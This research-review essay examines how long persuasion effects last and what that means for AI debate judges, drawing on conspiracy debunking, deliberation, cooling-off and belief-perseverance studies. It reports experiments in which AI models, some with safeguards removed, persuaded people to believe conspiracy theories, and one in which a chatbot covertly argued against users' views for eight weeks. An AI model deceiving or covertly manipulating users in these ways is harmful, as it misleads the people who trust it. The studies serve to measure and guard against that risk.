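A more promising explanation is that a fact can settle whether a conspiracy theory is true, but not whether a policy is worth adopting. Someone who believes that aircraft spray chemicals on the population may give up the idea on learning that the trails are condensed water vapour. Someone who learns that a road charge shortened bus journeys in another city still has to weigh that benefit against the cost to night-shift workers. They will have to weigh everything again the next time they are asked, and may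 give the bus journeys a different weight.

*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment that varied how an AI system argued against conspiracy theories, offers some support for this. Telling the AI to be brief halved the length of its messages and cut the number of claims by about a third, but belief still fell by 13.8 points, with no detectable loss of effect. Telling it only to provide relevant facts and counterarguments, without an instruction to persuade, also made no detectable difference. One or two good rebuttals may be enough to undermine a conspiracy theory, while policy attitudes seem to respond to a large number of claims that people later forget. The comparison is rough, because the policy experiment cut the number of claims by two-thirds, and a cut that large might have weakened the debunking as well.

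How long a change lasts could also depend on what people hear afterwards. Someone who has dropped a false belief will find their new view confirmed whenever they check a reliable source, while someone who has moved towards a policy will keep meeting people who oppose it.

The conspiracy studies were also more personal than the policy studies, which assigned people a position to discuss. Each participant described a belief in their own words, and the AI responded to their reasons for it. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that giving the model details about each person increased the immediate effect of political persuasion by less than half a percentage point on average. Personalization might do more to make an effect last, but nobody seems to have tested this.

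Changes in factual beliefs can fade, as they did in Maertens and colleagues' climate experiment. A debate about road charges involves both factual and policy questions. If changes in factual beliefs also outlast changes in policy views after debates, judges may keep what they learned about bus journeys but drift back to their old view of the charge.

### False beliefs

In the conspiracy and misconception studies in the table, the AI argued for the truth, which could by itself explain why the belief changes lasted. To test this, researchers would have to persuade people of something false and measure their beliefs again later.

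In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI system argue either for it or against it. The first of their four studies had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The difference was not statistically significant, so the AI was not clearly more persuasive, on average, when it argued for the truth.

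The standard version of GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories. Telling it to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory. Among four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

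Nobody knows how long these false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers, for good ethical reasons, corrected participants before they left. They told every participant whom the AI had tried to mislead that it might have used false information. A second AI conversation then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points more sceptical than when they arrived. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction.

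The correction clearly works on the same day, but whether the effect lasts is an open question. Research on the sleeper effect gives some reason to ask, because the correction came after the persuasive message. People may well remember the second conversation better than they would an editor's note, since it was far more thorough. Still, a follow-up a few weeks later would be worthwhile, for the participants' sake as well as for science.

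Debunking produced very large changes more often than promotion did. When the AI debunked the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it promoted the theory. The effects of debunking might therefore last longer, if people who abandon a belief altogether are less likely to drift back than people who only become less sure of it. This is speculation, since it has not been measured.

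### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Outside experiments, few people spend a quarter of an hour with a chatbot that is openly trying to change their mind. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

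Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users to have an openly persuasive conversation.

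The comparison does not show which effect lasts longer. The open conversation came after the eight weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had not had that time to fade. If it faded like the effects in the UK studies, most of the 21 points would be gone within a couple of months. The covert effect had been building up and fading throughout the eight weeks, and may have been small mainly because the policy seldom came up.

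Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that how much AI persuasion matters in the real world may depend on how often people talk with AI, since repeated conversations could sustain or compound an effect that would otherwise fade. Kalla's experiment weakens that worry, because repeated use had little cumulative effect. But the persuasion in that experiment was hidden and occasional, and eight weeks of open argument might have had a different effect.

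### Persuasion without an opponent

Participants in these experiments could object to what the AI told them, and many did, but they had to come up with the objections themselves. Even in Lin and colleagues' election study, each voter talked to a chatbot that supported only one candidate. The misled participants in the conspiracy experiments heard the other side only after they had given their opinion, and the researchers told them which side to trust.

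The 14% of the belief change left after most of a year is a reasonable first guess for consultancy on policy questions, but it would be a mistake to apply it to debate, where the judge hears the strongest objections before reaching a verdict.

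## Does hearing both sides change what lasts?

A debate judge hears each side's objections to the other before giving a verdict, which could make the verdict either more or less durable than one reached in consultancy. Experiments suggest that opposing arguments largely cancel out when people hear them together, so a debate will often shift opinions less on average, leaving a smaller effect to fade. Some evidence also suggests that people who have heard both sides are harder to talk out of their opinion later. But all this evidence comes from people who read competing messages, watched election debates, discussed policy in groups or argued a side themselves, and none of them judged an AI debate.

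### How an opposing argument could matter later

Suppose the cases for and against the road charge are equally strong. A resident who hears only the case in favour may move somewhat towards it, then drift most of the way back within a month. A resident who hears both cases may not move at all. The second resident's verdict will look stable, but only because the debate didn't change their opinion.

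Hearing objections early could also protect a verdict against arguments the judge meets later. In an experiment that Lumsdaine and Janis published in 1953, American high-school students heard a radio programme arguing that the Soviet Union would be unable to make large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. One version gave only arguments for this conclusion, while the other also discussed those against it. Both versions changed opinions by similar amounts. A week later, some of the students heard a programme arguing the opposite, which wiped out nearly all of the one-sided version's effect but left most of the two-sided version's effect intact.

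The two-sided programme still argued for a single conclusion, so it was more like a consultant who admits some objections than a debate. An opponent in a debate would press the objections harder, which might better prepare the judge for hearing them again or might simply persuade the judge.

### Messages days or weeks apart

Chong and Druckman tested competing messages in two experiments, published in 2010 as *Dynamic Public Opinion*. Participants read arguments about either the Patriot Act, an American counter-terrorism law, or a proposal to manage urban growth. When people read both sides at the same time, the arguments cancelled each other out. When days or weeks separated the two sides, most people ended up closer to the side they had read last, because the effect of the earlier message had faded.

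The exceptions were people who evaluated the arguments as they read. In the Patriot Act experiment, Chong and Druckman encouraged this by asking some participants how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law. They asked others how dynamic the language was, which gave them no reason to form an opinion. Those asked about their support tended to keep the view they took from the first message, while the others followed the latest one.

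Debate judges hear both sides within minutes, so the latest message they get is whatever they read about road charges after the debate. Those who weighed the arguments while listening may keep their verdict even when a newspaper article later contradicts it. But keeping a verdict is weak evidence that it is sound, since Chong and Druckman's more careful readers held on to whichever side they had read first.

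The same fading can make the last speaker's advantage temporary. In the table's example, people hear two opposing arguments a week apart, each worth 12 points when heard. The table shows how much influence each argument keeps if it halves every week, and if it falls more slowly as time passes (to a half after one week, a third after two and a quarter after three).

| Influence left, in points | Right after the later argument | 1 week on | 4 weeks on |
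|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every week: earlier argument | 6 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Halving every week: later argument | 12 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Slowing decay: earlier argument | 6 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Slowing decay: later argument | 12 | 6 | 2.4 |

Under either assumption, the later argument's lead shrinks from 6 points to about 0.4, so arguing last could decide an immediate vote but make almost no difference a month later.

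This explanation does not work for speeches ten minutes apart. An influence that halves every week loses less than a tenth of one percent in ten minutes. If the last speaker in a short debate has an advantage, it must have another cause, such as the lack of a reply or a vivid phrase that fades within the hour. In Miller and Campbell's 1959 experiment, the second message had more influence only when it came a week after the first and people gave their opinions straight away. When the messages came back to back, neither had a reliable advantage immediately afterwards, but the first message had more influence a week later. Researchers should therefore randomise the speaking order and check its effect on both the immediate and the delayed verdicts.

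### Audiences at election debates

Like AI debate judges, people who watch an election debate hear both sides without arguing themselves. In the second American presidential debate of 1976, Gerald Ford said that there was no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe. Frederick Steeper analysed polling from the time and found that voters interviewed late that night leaned towards Ford as the winner. By the following evening, after a day of news coverage of the remark, voters named Jimmy Carter the winner by a wide margin.

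The pollsters reached different voters at different hours, so the polls did not test whether individuals keep their verdicts. They do show how much news coverage can contribute to a delayed verdict. The coverage may have improved people's judgement by pointing out a mistake they had missed, or it may have told them what everyone else thought.

In a field experiment before Sierra Leone's 2012 election, Bidwell, Casey and Glennerster filmed debates between parliamentary candidates and screened them in randomly chosen communities, with other communities as a control group. On election day, voters in the communities that saw the debates knew more about the candidates and were more likely to vote for the ones who had debated well. The effect of watching a debate can therefore last until people have to make a decision. But communities watched together and could discuss what they had seen, and candidates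 spent more on campaigning in the places that had screened their debate, either of which could have sustained the effect.

### A weekend of deliberation

Organised deliberation exposes people to opposing arguments for much longer. In September 2019, an event called America in One Room brought 523 registered voters to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend. They read balanced briefing materials, discussed five policy areas in groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) compared them with a control group of 844 voters who only answered the surveys.

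Both groups rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. On 26 of these, many Democrats and Republicans started at opposite extremes. After the weekend, the two parties' average ratings were significantly closer on 20 of the 26, while the control group hardly changed. Some shifts were very large. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a video about the results, reports that Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%, and Democratic support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from 83% to 59%.

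Ten months later, participants had moved most of the way back. Their average position on the 26 proposals, scored from most liberal to most conservative, still differed significantly from before the weekend. But when Fishkin and colleagues compared this with the control group's movement over the same ten months, the effect of deliberation appeared to vanish. The combined score may still hide lasting changes on particular subjects, because participants had moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four areas.

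Feelings towards the other party also warmed at first. Among those with the strongest policy views, Republicans' warmth towards Democrats rose from 5 to 29 on a 100-point scale, and Democrats' warmth towards Republicans rose from 8 to 24. According to PolicyEd, most of this increase had also disappeared a year later.

Interest in politics lasted better. Participants followed the presidential campaign more closely than the control group did, and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which parties controlled the House and the Senate. That knowledge had not increased by the end of the weekend, so they had apparently picked it up on their own in the following months.

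The most surprising difference was in voting. A year after the event, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues argue that deliberation engaged people in the middle of the political spectrum who had previously paid little attention. Using a model, they also estimate that changes in policy views during the weekend indirectly raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall and 6 in the middle group.

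If that is right, a change of opinion can affect a decision a year later even though the opinion has mostly faded. But 2 points are only a small part of the gap, and the model assumes that nothing unmeasured influenced both people's changes of opinion and their votes. People willing to spend a weekend in Dallas may also have differed from those who only filled in surveys. At the start, though, the two groups gave similar answers on most questions of political knowledge and on how they saw people who disagreed with them.

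Fishkin and colleagues think policy should be guided by the answers people give while the issues are fresh and they have just engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards, memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news sources, so Fishkin and colleagues do not regard the return to old policy views as a failure of deliberation. If they are right, the immediate verdict deserves more weight than the delayed one.

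### Arguing for the other side

*The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* followed up people who had argued a case themselves. Its 203 participants, mostly students, had an opinion on a divisive issue such as abortion or military aid to Ukraine. The researchers paired people who held the same opinion and randomly chose one of each pair to pretend to hold the opposite one. After 25 minutes of preparation, the pair debated by anonymous text chat for up to 25 minutes. In separate sessions, other participants wrote an essay for their own side or the opposing side instead of debating. Everyone could earn a bonus for both being persuasive and seeming like a genuine believer.

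The researchers measured participants' opinions and their warmth towards people on each side of the issue, using the lower of the two warmth ratings to gauge hostility. The table shows the average change, in standard deviations, among people assigned to the opposing side. Positive numbers mean less hostility or movement towards the opposing position. The follow-up came two to six weeks later.

| | Debated | Wrote an essay |
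|---|---|---|
| Reduction in hostility, immediately | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Reduction in hostility, at follow-up | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| Change of position, immediately | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Change of position, at follow-up | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| People who returned | 46 of 75 | 13 of 25 |

Writing reduced hostility more than debating did at first, but only the reduction from debating was still detectable at the follow-up. The researchers suggest that having to defend an unfamiliar position against live objections made the new attitude more durable. Changes of position lasted after both tasks.

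The evidence for a difference between debating and writing is weak. Only 13 of the people who wrote for the opposing side came back, and their result at follow-up could be anything from a moderate increase in hostility (0.60) to a modest reduction (0.30). The researchers also ran all the debates before the writing sessions instead of randomly assigning people to debate or write. Among the debaters, who were randomly assigned a side, arguing the opposing side did not reduce hostility significantly more than arguing one's own (difference at follow-up 0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.56).

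People who debated for their own side are more relevant here because they heard the opposing case from someone trying to win. They moved 0.19 standard deviations towards it immediately, and the published comparisons imply a shift of about 0.28 at the follow-up. This small change had not faded, but some of it may be regression to the mean, because everyone started with a definite opinion and there was no control group that only answered the surveys.

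After giving their immediate answers, participants judged other people's debates or essays from the same session, choosing the better argument and guessing who was pretending. They gave these verdicts only once. What they read as judges may also have influenced their answers weeks later, so it is harder to tell whether their own debate caused the lasting changes. Winning did not reliably affect how much people changed their own minds.

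### Arguing with a chatbot

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans argued about political issues, most of them with an AI chatbot, and 350 returned after two weeks. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Some participants defended their own view against the chatbot's attacks, while others had to argue against their own view as the chatbot defended it.

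Defending one's own view initially reduced polarisation more than arguing the opposing side. Participants who defended their own view moved further towards the other side's position, and the gap between how favourably they saw people who agreed and disagreed with them narrowed more. Both differences were about 0.2 standard deviations. Zhu and colleagues had expected the opposite, since earlier classroom studies supported making students argue against their own views. They attribute the changes to the chatbot's opposing arguments, which only those defending their own side had to face.

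The improvement in feelings had disappeared by the start of the next session. But the later questions were about people on either side of a new issue, so feelings about the original issue may have lasted better than this suggests.

Participants who argued against their own view showed no significant change within either session in their general tendency to consider other people's perspectives, but their scores rose by 0.58 points during the two weeks between sessions. Zhu and colleagues compare this to the sleeper effect. They suggest that the chatbot's eloquent defence of what participants already believed gave them a reason to discount the arguments they had made themselves, and that they forgot this reason sooner than the arguments.

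The idea is interesting, but the finding is weak. The rise was small (0.17 standard deviations) and came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. They looked at several periods and outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, and the comparison group, who wrote without a chatbot, had only ten members at that point. Neither side of the argument significantly changed this tendency over the whole experiment. A third of participants also dropped out between sessions, and women and Republicans were more likely to leave.

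### Which findings apply to a judge

Chong and Druckman's results apply most directly, because their participants read competing arguments and then gave an opinion, much as a judge does. Opposing arguments should also cancel out in debates between well-matched opponents. This is less clear when one debater is much better, or when a rebuttal refutes the other side's main point.

The deliberation results suggest that a debate's effect may not last over long intervals. A weekend of balanced discussion involves much more exposure than a short AI debate, and its average effect on policy views was gone within ten months. The effect of a debate on road charges could last somewhat better because it concentrates on one proposal, while the participants in Dallas considered 47 and then went home to a bitter election campaign. They also talked face to face with people who disagreed with them, which a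 judge reading a transcript does not do, and this may explain why their interest in politics increased.

The two experiments on arguing a side are the least relevant to judges. Their participants had to produce arguments, answer objections and sometimes pretend to believe the opposite of what they thought, so any lasting effect is weak evidence about someone who only listens. It might apply to judges who have to write out the best case for the losing side before giving a verdict, but that would change the debate procedure and need its own test.

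### Comparing debate with consultancy after a delay

A direct comparison would randomly assign residents to a debate about the road charge, a consultant who supports it, a consultant who opposes it, or no discussion. All would answer the same question immediately and again a month later.

The researchers should compare the procedures by how many points of influence remain, because the percentage retained can be misleading. Suppose consultancy moves verdicts 13 points towards the consultant's side and 40% of that shift lasts, while a debate moves them 3 points towards the more skilful side and 80% lasts. The debate's effect is twice as durable, but it leaves 2.4 points of influence while consultancy leaves 5.2, so someone worried about manipulation would still prefer the debate. The researchers should also pick the more skilful side at random and give the consultant the same advantage.

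The number of judges who give a different verdict the next time also matters. If 20% of debate judges and 25% of consultancy judges changed their answers, a study would need about 1,100 returning judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A lower rate after debate could mean that fewer judges had moved during the session, so the opening verdict matters as well. Comparing only the judges who changed sides during the session would mean comparing unlike groups, because someone who switches after hearing both cases may have had a weaker opinion to begin with or may have found one argument especially strong.

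Session length could also affect the comparison. A consultant who speaks for as long as both debaters together has twice as much time as either debater to make a case. If the consultant speaks for only as long as one debater, the debate judges spend twice as long thinking about road charges as the consultancy judges do. Running consultancy at both lengths would show whether any difference comes from the opposing arguments or from the time spent.

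Finally, the researchers could test whether hearing a rebuttal makes a verdict harder to change. After collecting the delayed verdicts, they would show a random half of each group an argument against the answer each judge had just given, then ask everyone again. Some arguments should repeat points from the debate, and others should be new to all the judges. If debate judges resisted the repeated points better than consultancy judges but changed their answers equally often after the new ones, the debate probably prepared them for particular objections without making their verdicts firmer in general.

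## Does waiting make a judgment better?

Waiting can change a judge's verdict in three ways: anger or excitement from the debate can subside, the judge can think about the arguments or check the facts, and the judge can forget what the debaters said. The first two usually improve a judgement, while forgetting leaves the judge with less information. Experiments suggest that a pause changes some decisions, but they provide little evidence that time alone improves judgement.

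### Letting anger subside

Economists have studied delay with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split €10 with a responder. Both receive their shares if the responder accepts, and otherwise neither gets anything. Many responders reject very low offers, giving up money to punish a split they consider unfair.

In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) had 168 students play the game in pairs. Half the responders decided as soon as they saw the offer, while the other half first spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire. Those who decided immediately accepted none of the €1 offers and 16% of the €2 offers, while those who waited accepted 66% and 75%. The questionnaire's topic (favourite colours, logic puzzles or social justice) made no detectable difference, so the pause itself probably mattered. But each group had only 42 responders, and only some of them received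 low offers, so the percentages are rough.

*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) tested a 24-hour wait in an online experiment with 1,250 people. Proposers could offer to split ten units evenly or to keep eight for themselves. Responders gave an answer and then learned that they could revise it the next day. Depending on the version, each unit was worth either €1 in cash or a lottery ticket with the same expected value and a small chance of winning €500. The table shows how responders treated the uneven offer.

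| | Lottery tickets | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Responders who received the uneven offer | 112 | 94 |
| Rejected it at first | 27.7% | 42.6% |
| Rejected it a day later | 20.5% | 39.4% |
| Switched from rejecting to accepting | 11 people | 9 people |
| Switched from accepting to rejecting | 3 people | 6 people |

Similar numbers of people changed their minds in the two versions, but in the cash version the changes mostly cancelled out. Even the drop in the lottery version is uncertain, because the researchers used a one-sided test (p = 0.029), and a two-sided test on the same figures gives p = 0.057. They also had no group that answered twice without a day's wait, so some of the switching may have been ordinary wavering.

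Responders who changed their minds may have done so because they reconsidered the offer, rather than because their anger faded. When responders recalled how they had felt while making the final decision, those with the uneven offer still reported more anger than the others. Of the 11 people who switched to accepting lottery tickets, nine said something like two tickets are better than none. One responder admitted to having first wanted to get back at the proposer, but added that "in the end, reason implied my change of mind".

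One of several possible causes of the much larger effect in Grimm and Mengel's experiment is that their responders had not answered before the wait, while those in the online experiment had. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to contradict themselves, and a debate judge who gives an immediate verdict may feel the same reluctance. To test this, researchers could ask a random half of the judges to give no verdict until after the wait. If the two halves then differ in their support for the road charge, giving an immediate verdict has influenced the delayed one.

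Neither experiment can show that the later decisions were better. Accepting €2 leaves the responder richer, but someone who cares about fairness may have a good reason to refuse. Grimm and Mengel point out that if people's calmer choices reflect what they really want, it is unclear what their first choices reflected. Likewise, a judge's anger on behalf of night-shift workers might be a passing mood or a moral concern that ought to count.

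### Averaging two guesses

On factual questions, researchers can check whether a later answer is more accurate. In 2008 Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and its improvement over the first guess was larger after the three-week delay.

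Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan in *Measuring the crowd within again*. They confirmed that averaging helps, but did not confirm that it helps more after a wait. The table gives the mean squared error for both experiments (lower is more accurate).

| | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, no wait | 555 | 638 | 508 |
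| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, no wait | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The second guess was worse than the first every time, even after three weeks. The instruction to give a different answer may explain some of this, because it pushed people away from their best guess. Still, these results support combining an early judgement with a late one rather than replacing the early one.

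Averaging two guesses works because their errors partly cancel. In the simplest case, the two guesses are equally accurate, people have no shared tendency to guess too high or too low, and the errors correlate at r. Averaging then cuts the mean squared error by (1 − r)/2, which is 10% when r is 0.8 and 25% when r is 0.5. Waiting can lower r, because people forget how they reached their first answer and start afresh. This forgetting helps only because the researcher has kept the first guess and can average it with the second.

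A much larger dataset suggests that waiting does make the average of two guesses more accurate. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed 1.2 million guesses at the number of objects in a container at Dutch casinos, where the players with the closest guesses shared €100,000. Averaging a player's first two guesses reduced the error by 16% to 18% when the player submitted them together, and by about 30% when they were more than five weeks apart. The correlation between the guesses fell from over 0.8 to about 0.5. However, players chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't.

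Asking someone else helped more than asking the same person again, even after a wait. Averaging five or ten guesses from one player was less accurate than averaging one guess each from two players. Van Dolder and van den Assem explain this by splitting each error into a bias that everyone shares, a personal bias and random noise. Averaging one person's guesses cancels only the noise, and personal bias varied about twice as much as the noise.

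A researcher could average confidence ratings in the same way. A judge who is 90% sure of the road charge after the debate and 40% sure a month later would count as 65% sure. This would reduce the effect of passing moods, but it would keep half of whatever rhetoric added to the first rating and all of the judge's lasting bias. Adding more judges would reduce the effect of personal bias on the factual parts of the question. On the value parts, judges may differ because they care about different things, and averaging their answers would then give a compromise that may be no more accurate.

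### Leaving it to the unconscious

Some psychologists have argued that a wait helps most when people don't think about the problem. Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues (2006), in *On Making the Right Choice*, gave participants twelve facts about each of four cars. Some then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. The anagram solvers were better at picking the car with the most good features. When there were only four facts about each car, conscious thinkers generally chose well. The researchers concluded that people should leave complex choices to unconscious thought, and saw no reason why this would not also apply to political choices.

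Each group had only 18 to 22 people. A simpler explanation is that four minutes of going over the facts about the cars could have muddled people's memories, because the facts were easy to confuse, according to a letter in *Science* reproduced in *Complex Choices Better Made Unconsciously?* (Bownds, 2006). A judge who thinks about a debate without a transcript could misremember it in a similar way.

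A larger test did not reproduce the effect. In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) had 399 students make one choice after thinking and another after three minutes of word-search puzzles, under the conditions that supporters of the theory considered most favourable. The students chose the best option 58.2% of the time after thinking and 61.9% of the time after the puzzles, a difference that was not significant. In six earlier experiments by supporters, the combined figures had been 31% after thinking and 62% after distraction. The researchers also pooled 61 results and found a small average advantage for distraction, but it disappeared when they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

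There is therefore no good evidence that a judge will unconsciously work out the road charge question while waiting. A judge with a month to reconsider may not spend long consciously thinking about it either. In the replication by Nieuwenstein and colleagues, students who could think for as long as they liked took 23 seconds on average.

### Cooling-off rules in consumer law

For decades, lawmakers have given buyers time to reconsider a purchase. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule lets people cancel most purchases from door-to-door sellers within three business days. European Union law gives buyers fourteen days to withdraw from most purchases made online, by telephone or on the doorstep, and for goods the period usually starts on delivery. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) explains that supporters of the American rule wanted to protect people from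 the "hard sell" by letting them recover from the sales talk and compare prices once the salesperson had left.

Few buyers cancel. In 2010 Sovern's research assistants surveyed 155 American businesses that gave customers written notice of their right to cancel. Of these, 35% said customers never cancelled in time, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only about one in ten of the businesses they called agreed to take part, so the figures may not be typical. In Australia, Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) estimates that 8% of the state's consumers had used a cooling-off right in the previous two years. This is a share of people, not purchases, so the share of purchases cancelled could still be low.

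One reason is that most buyers are content. Sovern describes a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 American consumers, none of whom had used the three-day rule. Only 28 buyers were less than very satisfied with their purchase, and most of those did nothing about it. Asked why they hadn't acted, 63% said they weren't that dissatisfied, 27% thought it would do no good, 27% didn't want to offend the salesperson, and 19% found it too much trouble. About four in five buyers also received the product after the three days were over, which limited what they could learn during the wait.

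Some buyers may also overlook their right to cancel. Among the businesses in Sovern's own survey that gave only written notice, 53% said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also told customers in person. The rules may still be useful even if few buyers cancel. Sovern said in an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that sellers may offer better deals because they know that buyers can back out.

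These figures are a poor guide to how many judges would change a verdict, because a buyer who does nothing keeps the purchase, while a researcher asks every judge to decide again. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that people offered a cooling-off period stuck with their choice even when they thought the alternative was better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. In the online bargaining experiment, where every responder got an email, 93% of those with the uneven offer made a second decision and 14% changed their answer. An organisation that let judges withdraw a verdict but didn't ask them to decide again would probably see few withdrawals, and this would not show that the other judges still agreed with their verdicts.

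Consumer Affairs Victoria concludes that cooling-off periods help most when people had little time before signing, were under pressure or temporarily emotional, or are likely to learn something new during the wait. People rarely use them for retirement homes or building work, because those with doubts tend to pull out during the long negotiations. By the same logic, a delay should matter more for a judge who has only heard a fifteen-minute debate than for one who has studied the road charge for weeks.

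### What the judge does in the interval

The simplest protocol is to leave judges alone until they are asked again. Steegen and colleagues did this, and asked participants not to look up the answers or discuss them. Leaving judges alone is the best way to measure how long a debate's influence lasts unaided, but it is little help in explaining why a judge changed sides. The cause could be a calmer mood, further thought, forgetting or wavering.

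Judges could instead re-read the transcript just before the second verdict, so that forgetting would explain little of any change. A judge who reverses their verdict may have spotted a gap in the winning side's argument, or may simply be in a calmer mood. But re-reading repeats the rhetoric along with the evidence, so an unchanged verdict may only mean that the same rhetoric persuaded the judge again.

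A neutral summary reminds judges of the arguments without repeating the original wording. If judges who read the summary change their verdicts more often than judges who re-read the transcript, the wording probably helped to win the first verdict. But neutral summaries are hard to write. Someone who shortens a night-shift worker's story to "some low-paid workers would pay more" is treating the details as rhetoric, when they may have helped the judge understand the cost. Giving both sides equal space can also make a one-sided debate look close. One check is to have two people write separate summaries and give each judge one at random. If verdicts depend on which summary the judges read, at least one of the summaries isn't neutral.

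The fourth option is to have judges check the debaters' claims. Suppose the winning side said that a similar charge halved bus journey times elsewhere, and the judge finds that it cut them by only a tenth. A change of verdict for that reason is the most likely kind to be an improvement, though the judge may still have reasoned well the first time, given what they had heard. Checking can settle only the factual parts of the question, and some judges will look only for support for what they already decided. Others may ask a chatbot and get another one-sided argument, so the researcher should have judges record what they consulted.

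Judges can re-read the material, use summaries and check facts without waiting a month. A researcher could have some judges do this right after the debate and others four weeks later, and give the same materials at the same times to groups that saw no debate. If fact-checking changes as many verdicts on the day of the debate as it does a month later, the changes are due to the checking rather than the delay.

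### How long to wait

Ten minutes may be enough to change a decision made in anger, and a day is long enough for most people who are going to think a decision over. The effect of rhetoric may take longer to fade, and by then the judge will also have forgotten some of the evidence.

Suppose polished delivery and sound evidence each add 6 points to support for the road charge, but the effect of the delivery halves every four days and the effect of the evidence every four weeks. These rates are invented for illustration.

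| | Immediately | 1 day | 1 week | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from delivery | 6 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | under 0.1 | 0 |
| Points from evidence | 6 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Share due to evidence | 50% | 54% | 74% | 89% | 98% | 100% |

The share of the remaining effect due to evidence keeps rising, but after 12 weeks hardly any effect remains. A reasonable compromise is to wait until the effect of evidence exceeds that of delivery by the most points. If the two effects start out equal and fade at constant rates a (delivery) and b (evidence), this happens at t = ln(a/b) ÷ (a − b), which is about 13 days in this example.

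The rates could also be reversed. A moving story may stay with a judge longer than a statistic, as the doorstep experiments on personal stories suggest. If the two rates in the example were swapped, 89% of the effect remaining after two weeks would come from delivery, and the delayed verdict would be a worse guide than the immediate one. Nobody has measured these rates for AI debates, so it would be rash to treat any single interval as the right one.

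It would be better to re-ask one random group of judges after a day and another after two to four weeks. The next-day group will have had time to calm down but will still remember most of the debate. A random half of the later group could read a neutral summary first. If support for the charge stays the same after a day but is lower in the later group, a passing mood probably doesn't explain the drop. If support is lower only among judges who did not see the summary, the researcher should not treat their later verdicts as more considered.

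## Why might a verdict hold for the wrong reasons?

Judges may keep the same verdict after the delay because of reflection or entrenchment. Reflection means holding or revising a verdict because of reasons one has weighed and would still respond to. Entrenchment means holding it out of commitment, identity or habit, regardless of the reasons. Psychologists have found several ways that taking a position can lead people to keep it, although a large replication cast doubt on one of the best-known explanations.

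### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

People sometimes keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless, which psychologists call belief perseverance. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, demonstrated it in two experiments with 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers told them they had done well or badly. The researchers then admitted that they had assigned the results at random in advance, but participants' views of their own ability still reflected the false results.

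In the second experiment, other people watched the session, including the admission, and also kept their first impressions of the participants' ability. These observers weren't judging their own results, so pride can't fully explain why their impressions lasted. A debate judge is more like these observers than like the participants.

A likely reason is that people had already thought of explanations for the results. Someone who hears that she is good at the task may remember that friends often confide in her, and she still has that memory after learning that the result was meaningless. Similarly, a judge who hears that a road charge halved bus times in another city may reason that fewer cars meant fewer hold-ups. The judge may go on believing in a large effect after learning that a debater invented the figure.

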